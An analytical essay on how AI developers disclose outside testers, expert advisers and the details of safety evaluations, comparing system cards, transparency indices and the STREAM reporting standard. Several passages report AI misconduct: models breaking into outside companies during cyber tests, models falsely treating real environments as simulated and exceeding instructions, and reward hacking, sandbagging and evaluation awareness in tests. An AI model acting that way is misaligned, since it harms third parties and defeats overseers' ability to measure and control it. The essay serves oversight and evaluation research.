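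If outside testers find no problems, it could mean that the safeguards were strong or that the testers weren't very good. If OpenAI had named the organisations, readers could use their record against other models to judge which is more likely. The long relationships make naming them more important, because a firm that has worked on several launches knows the safeguards well but may also depend on the next contract.

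OpenAI also rarely names individuals. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for three new biology tests, and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop on threats. It names none of them, and gives fields only for the people at the workshop. It does name companies that supplied material for its biology tests, including Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio, but identifies an academic who provided unpublished data on bat coronaviruses only as a "collaborator". A scientist in that field may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but it's harder to see why four commercial red-teaming organisations would, and OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

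### What a name can't guarantee

A well-known name in a system card can also reassure readers too much. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, has a section headed "UK AISI Cyber Safeguard Testing", followed by one on external red-teaming campaigns. Someone skimming the contents would probably assume that the institute had checked the safeguards the public got.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI couldn't properly run the tests needed to verify that version. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. This is slightly too strong, because outsiders took part in the red-teaming campaigns, though their confirmation also reached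 the public through OpenAI.

The list of named testers can also change from one model to the next. The GPT-5.5 card had a section for CAISI, the American government's testing centre. In the Astra card, OpenAI credits none of the outside evaluations of alignment, monitoring or dangerous capabilities to CAISI, although Sam Altman told a journalist that the company had submitted Astra for federal review.

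### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, has a short section called "External testing", which starts on page 11, with the next chapter starting on page 12, according to the table of contents. Anthropic also mentions tests by UK AISI on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes UK AISI's first-person assessment ("We judge that") in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the card. Quoting the institute directly is better for readers than a third-person summary because it shows exactly which judgement is the institute's.

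Anthropic's summaries can be much less detailed. In June 2026 it published a joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic says that the model is still well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". The sentence gives the tester and the risk, but "consistent with" would be true whether METR confirmed the conclusion independently or merely found nothing to contradict it in a brief test.

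Naming a tester lets readers look for the tester's own account. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tests whether models sabotage safety research. The researchers placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in simulations where each acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. They also studied whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use. UK AISI appears to have used the same set of tests on Astra, where it found no unprompted sabotage. OpenAI gives the test only a few lines, but readers can consult the institute's paper to understand what the result means.

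A reader looking for outside testers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro has to check three documents. As Samadi points out, Google spread its public safety case for the model across a model card, a supplement on methods and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework behind that report covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The report is older than the OpenAI and Anthropic cards above, so Google's practice may have changed since.

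A commenter on thezvi's review of these documents complains that Google didn't name the outside institutions that tested Gemini 3. The commenter suggests that if the testers were known, they could at least confirm Google's basic facts on release day and say that they had no overwhelming objection, even if their full reports took longer. This seems a modest request, since Google could list the names without waiting for the reports. On its safety page, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company plenty of discretion.

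xAI shows what happens when a company publishes nothing at release, as TIME reported of Grok 4 in August 2025. Without a report, the public had no document in which to look for outside testers at all. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it later than the date on its first page. In both cases people had been using the model for weeks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and xAI says that it describes its methods and results for dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation.

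### Two attempts to score the companies

Each company organises its documents differently, so it is hard to compare companies fairly by reading one card at a time. Two organisations have tried to solve this by asking the same questions about every company.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which draws on the system card for o3 and o4-mini, gives the question for each indicator, OpenAI's disclosure, the evidence, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point. OpenAI got only one point across the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners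 can block it.

The scoring is strict about vague language. OpenAI disclosed that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering", and Stanford CRFM gave the statement zero because it contained no substantive information about the methods. By that standard, "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" in the Astra overview would also earn nothing without the details further down. Another indicator covers whether a third party has direct access to the training data. To get the point, a company generally has to name at least one such party, and that party must be financially independent of the company.

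The index measures openness, though, not good conduct. A company can earn the point on data workers' pay and protections by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. It can earn another by stating that a contract forbids it to reveal what it pays for data. These rules are sensible for a transparency index, but they mean that a company with a high score could still have poor practices. A zero is also ambiguous, since a company can get one for saying something vague or for saying nothing.

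The other comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), tries to judge companies' conduct. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that included six questions about outside testing before release. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

Three of the six "Risk Assessment" indicators concern outsiders: independent review of safety evaluations, external safety testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. The other three cover the company's internal tests.

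| Company | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | No |

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, so the lead must be small. All three Chinese companies and the European company Mistral failed in this area, although Z.ai answered the survey.

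A company that got an F may still have had outsiders test its models without the experts knowing, because they could grade only what the institute had found or the company had told it. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so readers can't work out a separate grade for outside testing from the published one. Google DeepMind's C+, for instance, doesn't show whether strong internal testing made up for weak disclosure about outsiders.

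The institute's own views on AI risk affect some parts of the index. Under "Information Sharing", companies are judged partly on whether they answered the institute's survey and whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither indicator affects the Risk Assessment grade, which is a reason to use that grade rather than the overall one for questions about testing. The institute names all seven experts but keeps their individual grades confidential. Because of the June cut-off, the grades don't take account of the Opus 5 or Astra cards.

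### Why it matters who ran the test

Knowing who tested a model helps readers judge the result, but the tester can also affect whether the test is safe. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside companies during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The people who set up such a test have to keep a model with strong hacking abilities away from real computers, and people who are good at measuring those abilities may not be good at containing the model.

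The incidents changed how Anthropic described its own models. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI based its new test for Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their instructions. A model that treats a test as a harmless exercise can therefore still cause real harm if the tester has left a connection open.

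In the Astra card, OpenAI states that UK AISI's tests could reach no real network and that other AI models simulated the results of every action. It says that Irregular "reported conducting evaluations in sandboxed environments without public internet access", which leaves open whether OpenAI checked. OpenAI gives no comparable assurance for the four unnamed organisations, whose main subjects include hacking and bypassing safeguards, the two where a containment failure could do the most damage. If one of their tests did reach a real company, that company would have to ask OpenAI who was responsible.

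## How much do companies say about the experts who advise them?

Advisers are harder to trace than testers. Testing organisations such as Apollo Research often publish their own reports, but a psychiatrist who grades chatbot answers for OpenAI probably won't, so readers depend almost entirely on the company for information about advisers. In its work on mental health, for example, OpenAI named the members of a small advisory council but gave little more than a head count for a much larger group of clinicians.

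### The 170 mental health experts

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. OpenAI had released the improvements on October 3 in an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI describes the work of experts from its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The experts wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, and gave high-level feedback on OpenAI's approach.

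Each expert did "one or more" of these, so someone who joined a single feedback call could count the same as someone who graded answers for weeks. The figure of 60 countries is for the whole network, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of them the 170 experts represent. "Mental health experts" is also a slightly generous label. Most readers would probably picture specialists, but the group includes primary care practitioners as well as psychiatrists and psychologists. Consulting family doctors makes sense, because they often see distressed patients first.

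OpenAI also says where the advice entered its process. The company writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad answers in sensitive conversations. Outside experts review its definitions and policies, and OpenAI then trains the model and measures how often its answers comply. If a guide gives poor advice about answering someone with delusions, for example, a model could score well by following it.

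The company published three kinds of results for each of three subjects.

| Subject | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: compliance in August and October versions of GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (sample of 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (sample of 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
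| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (sample of 507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The three samples total 1,814 responses, which matches OpenAI's statement that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 170 experts did this reviewing.

At the top of the announcement, OpenAI mentions the 170 experts and a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses in the same sentence. OpenAI estimated that reduction itself from real ChatGPT use, though a reader could easily think the experts had measured it. In the clinicians' ratings, unsatisfactory responses fell by 39–52%.

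The two ranges also use different baselines. OpenAI's estimate compares the October model with the August version of GPT-5, but the published clinicians' ratings compare it with GPT-4o, an older model. Some of the improvement clinicians saw may therefore have come from the earlier move to GPT-5. OpenAI says the clinicians compared the new model with "previous models", so it may also have ratings for the August version, but it didn't publish any.

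OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates for the clinicians' ratings either. If clinicians had objected to 10% of GPT-4o's answers on suicide, a 52% fall would be reassuring, because they would object to about 5% of the new model's. If they had objected to 60%, they would still object to about 29%.

### How often the clinicians agreed

Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this range, which a company that only wanted to impress people would have left out. Some disagreement is normal in medicine, and two good psychiatrists could easily differ on how firmly a chatbot should challenge a frightening belief.

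The range is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians approved of the answers. Two people who judged each answer by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Statisticians often correct for such luck with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance agreement is 50%, OpenAI's range of agreement rates gives a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. But if two raters each approve 80% of answers, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and the same range gives a kappa of only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish the approval rates readers would need to check that description.

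It also doesn't explain what it did when clinicians disagreed. It could have taken a majority vote, asked a senior clinician to decide or followed its own guide. This matters for training as well as for testing, because the experts also wrote ideal answers. The disagreements matter little if they were mostly about minor points of tone, but they could also have been about when to send someone to a crisis line.

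### Reading the suicide figures

In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compliance with OpenAI's own standard rose from 77% to 91%. The failure rate dropped by about 61%, from 23% to 9%, but roughly one conversation in eleven still produced an answer that didn't meet the standard. Someone deciding whether to trust ChatGPT in a crisis needs to know the remaining failure rate as well as the improvement.

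These scores came from automated evaluations, not from the clinicians. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad answers and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so they don't show that ChatGPT fails one in eleven people who mention suicide.

Choosing hard cases can also make an improvement look larger. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, that it built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models didn't handle ideally. This put the older model at a disadvantage, and even a modestly different model might have scored better. The jump from 27% to 92% for severe mental health symptoms is still impressive, but it probably overstates how much ChatGPT improved for a typical user.

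The addendum doesn't include the rise from 77% to 91%. OpenAI instead reports two self-harm scores. The score for conversations about intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and the score for requests for instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. Failures fell by about 47% and 44%, which is good progress but less than 61%. These may be different tests, but OpenAI doesn't explain how they relate.

The two documents also describe what looks like the same mental health test in different ways. According to the announcement, 92% of answers complied with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". The addendum gives a score of 92.6%, but that score measures how often the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. An answer can avoid forbidden content and still be unhelpful to someone in distress, so 92% may not be the share of good answers.

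Even a low failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week. OpenAI estimates that failures in real use fell by 65% but does not say how many remained.

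### What OpenAI left out

The October announcement doesn't name any of the 170 experts. OpenAI also doesn't say how it selected them, what it paid them, if anything, or how many worked on each task. It doesn't describe any advice it rejected, although for gpt-oss it explained why it had rejected some recommendations.

OpenAI hasn't listed the experts' names in its main announcements on the subject since then, but the number of experts has changed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap* gives the earliest figure in the table below, from a company statement of September 2, 2025. The later figures come from OpenAI's October announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026).

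| Date | Whom OpenAI said it had worked with |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 90 physicians from 30 countries |
| October 2025 | More than 170 mental health experts, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists |
| May 2026 | More than 170 mental health experts, and a network of more than 260 licensed physicians |
| August 2026 | More than 260 mental health experts |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. In May, OpenAI's whole network had roughly 260 members, whom it described as physicians. By August, the company was using the same number for mental health experts. It may have recruited about 90 more specialists over the summer, or it may have relabelled the entire network. Readers can't tell which without a breakdown by profession.

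OpenAI did become more informative about its advisers' expertise. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) says the company's advisers included psychiatrists and psychologists with expertise in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm. They advised on "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. The experts helped decide when the system should create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long the model should consider it. These details are much more useful than a head count because readers can see which questions the experts addressed and whether they had the right background.

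Critics had wanted firmer evidence from the start. Sam Altman said on October 14, 2025 that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's serious mental health problems, as Keegan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*. OpenAI didn't publish the figures above until 13 days later. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, demanded in a New York Times essay that it prove its claims. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports Adler's view that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about the harm to users.

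The October figures only partly meet Adler's demand. OpenAI gave results before and after the update and admitted that its clinicians disagreed, which is much better than Altman's bare assurance. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test conversations and ran the automated graders. Outsiders can't repeat the work without the conversations and scoring rules. Naming the 170 experts wouldn't fix that, but it would let journalists ask some of them whether they agreed with the company's account.

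Some clinicians were sceptical even before OpenAI brought in so many of their colleagues. In August 2025 a psychiatrist wrote in Psychiatric Times (2025) that OpenAI's promise to give mental health professionals a larger role sounded "great", but that past deception by the company and Altman made their plans hard to trust. More disclosure about the experts would help most with readers who, like this psychiatrist, like the idea but doubt the company.

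### A council whose members have names

OpenAI was much more open about its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it introduced on October 14, 2025, the same day as Altman's claim. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists each member's name, position and field. The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI keeps control, stating that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

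OpenAI says it consulted some of the council's members about parental controls before the council formally existed. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and they influenced the tone of those messages. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether members are paid, how long they serve or whether they can criticise the company publicly.

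Because OpenAI named the council's members, outsiders could check their expertise. The technology site Ars Technica pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). This was a fair criticism, given that a court case had already linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. OpenAI could reply that its physician network included suicide prevention specialists, as it said in May 2026. But those specialists are anonymous and work on narrower questions, so they don't fully make up for the lack of one on the council, which advises on the company's broader approach.

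Names also let readers notice when membership changes. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported eight original members, including Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six people, and neither Johansen nor Przybylski was among them. The page still had its original date and no explanation of the change. In August, OpenAI introduced Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy.

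Readers judging the council's independence would want to know that Johansen, one of its original members, had gone to work for OpenAI. There's nothing improper about hiring a former adviser, and Johansen may well have more influence as an employee. Readers could learn of the move by comparing two public documents, but nobody outside the company would know if several of the 170 clinicians had also taken jobs there.

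### Advice that OpenAI didn't want

Within hours of the council's introduction, Altman announced a plan on the social network X to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, known as "adult mode". OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

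The council's members argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to proceed.

The concern about minors was realistic. At times, OpenAI's age detection system reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have exposed around 12 million of them to erotic chats.

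OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved the feature indefinitely later that month. The council's opposition was one of several reasons. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers had struggled to filter out illegal sexual scenarios, some staff thought the feature didn't fit the company's mission, and some investors questioned risking its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web says the investors' objection may have been decisive.

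OpenAI resisted its council's advice in January, but by the end of March it had done roughly what the council wanted, though perhaps for commercial reasons. It also said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, which addresses one of the council's main concerns.

OpenAI's disclosure was worse than the outcome, because the public learned of the council's unanimous objection from a newspaper, months after the company had presented the council as a source of guidance. By contrast, OpenAI published a council member's praise in its May 2026 announcement of Trusted Contact, a feature that can alert a friend or relative if a user may be at risk of self-harm. The member, Georgia Tech professor Munmun De Choudhury, was presumably sincere, but readers who see only the praise will get a flattering picture of what the council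 thinks.

### Advisers who publish their advice

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is a useful comparison, although it has nothing to do with safety testing. In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. OpenAI said its latest internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, and many in the field were unhappy about how AI companies were using mathematics. The mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to form AGMAI as an independent body instead.

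AGMAI names its nine members on its website and says they are unpaid. It promises to publish its recommendations and offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Like the well-being council, it has no power over a company's decisions. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* adds that the group can give OpenAI unsolicited advice but won't advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress.

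One member, Hairer (2026), explains the terms himself in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He says that only the nine members take part in their conversations and that the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides technical support. He also says they have signed nothing that limits their public statements or whose advice they seek, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements". That exception could cover quite a lot, but he has still said more about the terms than OpenAI has said about its well-being council or its clinicians.

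Publishing advice lets outsiders argue about whether a company followed it. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical documents. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group that opposed the release, accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central position. According to AHM (2026), AGMAI's first advisory statement opened by saying that companies shouldn't test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

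The accusation isn't entirely convincing, because AGMAI's immediate task was to advise on releasing results that the model had already produced, which is different from running more tests. But people can debate this in public because they can read the advice, whereas they had to wait for a leak to learn about the advice on adult mode.

### Should companies name individual experts?

OpenAI doesn't explain in its October announcement why it withheld the clinicians' names, but there are several plausible reasons. The work concerns suicide, and by March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. A named psychiatrist could receive abuse from strangers who blame ChatGPT for a death, or calls from lawyers. Even in mathematics, Hairer, a prominent professor used to public attention, felt he had to respond to "a torrent of misinformation" the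 day after AGMAI's announcement.

A patient who finds their therapist on an OpenAI list might also worry, however wrongly, that their sessions are helping to train a chatbot. Hospitals and universities may forbid staff to lend their names to a commercial product. If OpenAI recruited people on the understanding that they would stay anonymous, it would be wrong to name them later without asking.

These are strong reasons not to publish a full list without consent, but OpenAI could still ask the experts for it. The council members agreed to appear by name, and some of the 170 experts would probably do the same. Even 40 names would let readers check qualifications and let reporters talk to people who did the work. OpenAI would need to say how many had declined, so that nobody mistook the named experts for the whole group.

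OpenAI could disclose other useful details without identifying anyone. It could say how many of the experts were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, and how many experts did each task. It could list the institutions where several of them work, leaving out small clinics whose names could identify someone. It could also publish the range of pay and say whether any expert had other financial ties to the company. Skilled clinicians deserve to be paid for their time, so OpenAI would have no need to hide a reasonable hourly rate.

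A summary of disagreements would probably help readers most. OpenAI already has the clinicians' ratings, so it could show which subjects they disagreed on and how it settled the difficult cases. It could also describe important recommendations it rejected and explain why, without naming who made them.

The main objection to publishing advice is that advisers may speak less frankly. AGMAI deals with this by publishing its recommendations but keeping its members' conversations private. OpenAI's council could do something similar, and if a product is still secret, the company could publish the advice after launching or abandoning the product.

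## What must be reported about a test before its result can be judged?

OpenAI published how often its clinicians agreed with one another about ChatGPT's answers, but readers couldn't interpret the figure without the clinicians' approval rates. Results from tests of dangerous abilities need even more context. A score of 60% on a biology test could be alarming or trivial, depending on the questions, the version of the model, how hard the testers tried and how well a human expert would have done.

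*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, with one of the most detailed lists of what readers need to judge the results. Its eight authors include staff from METR and SecureBio, which both test models before release. Three of the authors separately expanded an earlier checklist to cover faults they had seen in published reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to mark two real reports, to check whether their marks were similar.

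STREAM has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For each criterion, a company's report gets one point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the fuller requirement, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and no points otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the people who designed the test published it elsewhere.

Like Stanford's transparency index, STREAM measures only disclosure, so a company could get full marks for an honest description of a badly designed test.

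### What the test stands for

A company should first explain which threat a test addresses by stating who might misuse the model, what they might do with it, and which of its abilities would help them. In STREAM's sample answer, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant to that threat because such people usually lack practical skills. The same score would matter less for a state weapons programme, whose scientists can already troubleshoot their own experiments.

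Readers also need to see a sample question. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. One example, with the pathogen's name removed, would have made this much clearer. Publishing a single question does little harm to the rest of the test, even if that question ends up in a model's training data. The company should say whether its example is typical, since an unusually hard question would make the whole test look more demanding than it is.

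### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

The tested version of a model may be weaker than the one the public gets. STREAM requires a company that tested only an earlier version to estimate the difference in ability, though a short description in words is enough.

A test report should also disclose which safeguards were on. If a model refuses to answer half the questions, its low score shows that the safeguards worked on those questions. The model may still have the knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards could obtain it. Testing only a version without safeguards can also mislead, because the extra training that removes refusals sometimes makes a model slightly worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

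Elicitation is probably the hardest item to report well. Testers choose the prompts, the tools and the harness, which is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much these choices affect results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of a long task. In similar exercises, UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the best score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

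The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model has a probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one working exploit. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, where possible. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, the expected cost would be $200, which many attackers could afford.

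### Scoring, human baselines and uncertainty

Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark than open-ended ones, but models can sometimes find the right option from clues in the wording. Open-ended answers need graders, so readers should know who the graders were, what instructions they followed and how often they agreed. AI graders sometimes favour answers from models in their own family, so if one did the grading, the company should name it and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

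A human baseline shows what a model's score means in practice. Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how worrying the level was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. Their comparison is weaker on the virology test because the experts took a harder version than the model did, which shows why the details of a baseline matter.

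A score also needs a margin of error. For a test of n separate questions on which a model gets a proportion p right, a rough 95% margin is:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

On a 33-question test, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. With 330 questions, the margin would be about 5 points. If a company reports the 60% without the number of questions, readers cannot tell which margin applies.

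### The result that would have changed the decision

Companies run these tests to decide how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, so readers should know what result would have changed that decision. Otherwise, a company could explain away any score after seeing it.

STREAM's sample answer describes a troubleshooting test on which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to more testing. For full marks, the company must also say whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider.

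Researchers in medicine and psychology register their plans for similar reasons, but AI companies have a reasonable objection to fixed thresholds. The science is young, and a surprising result can show that the threshold was wrong. STREAM therefore lets a company change its interpretation if it says so. The company must also report whether its staff disagreed about the results and how long they had to consider them before release, since a safety team that got the results the night before a launch could hardly have changed the decision.

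### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of this information, such as the exact method the testers used to get past a safeguard, could help an attacker. STREAM lets companies withhold such details and still meet the criterion if they share the details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's attestation in the report.

An attestation is much better than a bare claim of secrecy, because a named organisation puts its reputation behind the missing detail. Readers must still trust that organisation's judgement, and the attestation's value depends on its wording. "We received the elicitation details" means only that the company sent a document, while "we reviewed the elicitation and found that it followed best practice" is a claim about quality. Companies also decide for themselves which details are too dangerous to publish, so they could withhold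 something merely embarrassing by calling it hazardous. The outside party is well placed to object if it has enough time and is free to speak.

### OpenAI's list

OpenAI wrote its playbook mainly for the outside evaluators who test its models. The playbook's list overlaps with STREAM but has different strengths, partly because it came out nine months later, when more tests involved models using tools over many steps.

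| Item | STREAM (2025) | OpenAI's playbook (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The threat, the type of attacker and the ability tested | Whether the test estimates a ceiling, compares systems or tests safeguards |
| Tasks | Number of questions, answer format and a sample | Enough detail to show which skills the test covers |
| Model | Exact version and active safeguards | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards |
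| Effort | Elicitation methods and resource limits | Elicitation methods, attempts, tokens, time and cost |
| Scoring | Answer key, graders and their agreement | How cheating, refusals and similar problems affected the score |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | Not on the list |
| Human comparison | A baseline, or a reason for not having one | Not on the list |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Required, including whether the company registered it beforehand | Not on the list |

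OpenAI's main addition is a set of validity checks. Evaluators should look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, and for sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly. They should also check for faulty tasks, refusals, and questions whose answers the model has already seen.

OpenAI illustrates sandbagging with a test by Apollo Research. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that someone was testing its alignment. A reader who saw only the correct answers would find the result more reassuring than it is.

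The three omissions are serious because an evaluator could follow OpenAI's whole list and still publish a score with no margin of error, nothing to compare it with, and no indication of what a bad result would have been. The playbook also lets evaluators leave out listed items because of "any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't ask for an attestation in place of what they leave out.

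OpenAI wants such lists to influence formal standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it says it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. If the people writing those criteria start from the playbook, it would help to add STREAM's statistical items.

### What reviewers found missing

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent the grades to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and 16 were partly or fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included sample questions, full elicitation details and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

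Reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria than this combined total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another on biological risk. Google DeepMind's best was 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports then available, so most other companies would probably have scored lower. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, so the scores may not describe current practice.

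*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) looked beyond chemistry and biology. It reviewed 68 papers on reporting problems, then tried to fill in a standard form for three models using what their developers had published. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, the researchers could not determine the scoring metric or the prompting method for any of the 13 benchmark results. They found no safety results for Gemini or for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Base. OLMo 2's developers reported a single average safety score of 80.6 across six datasets, which could hide a very poor result on one of them. The researchers found no outside risk assessment for any of the three models.

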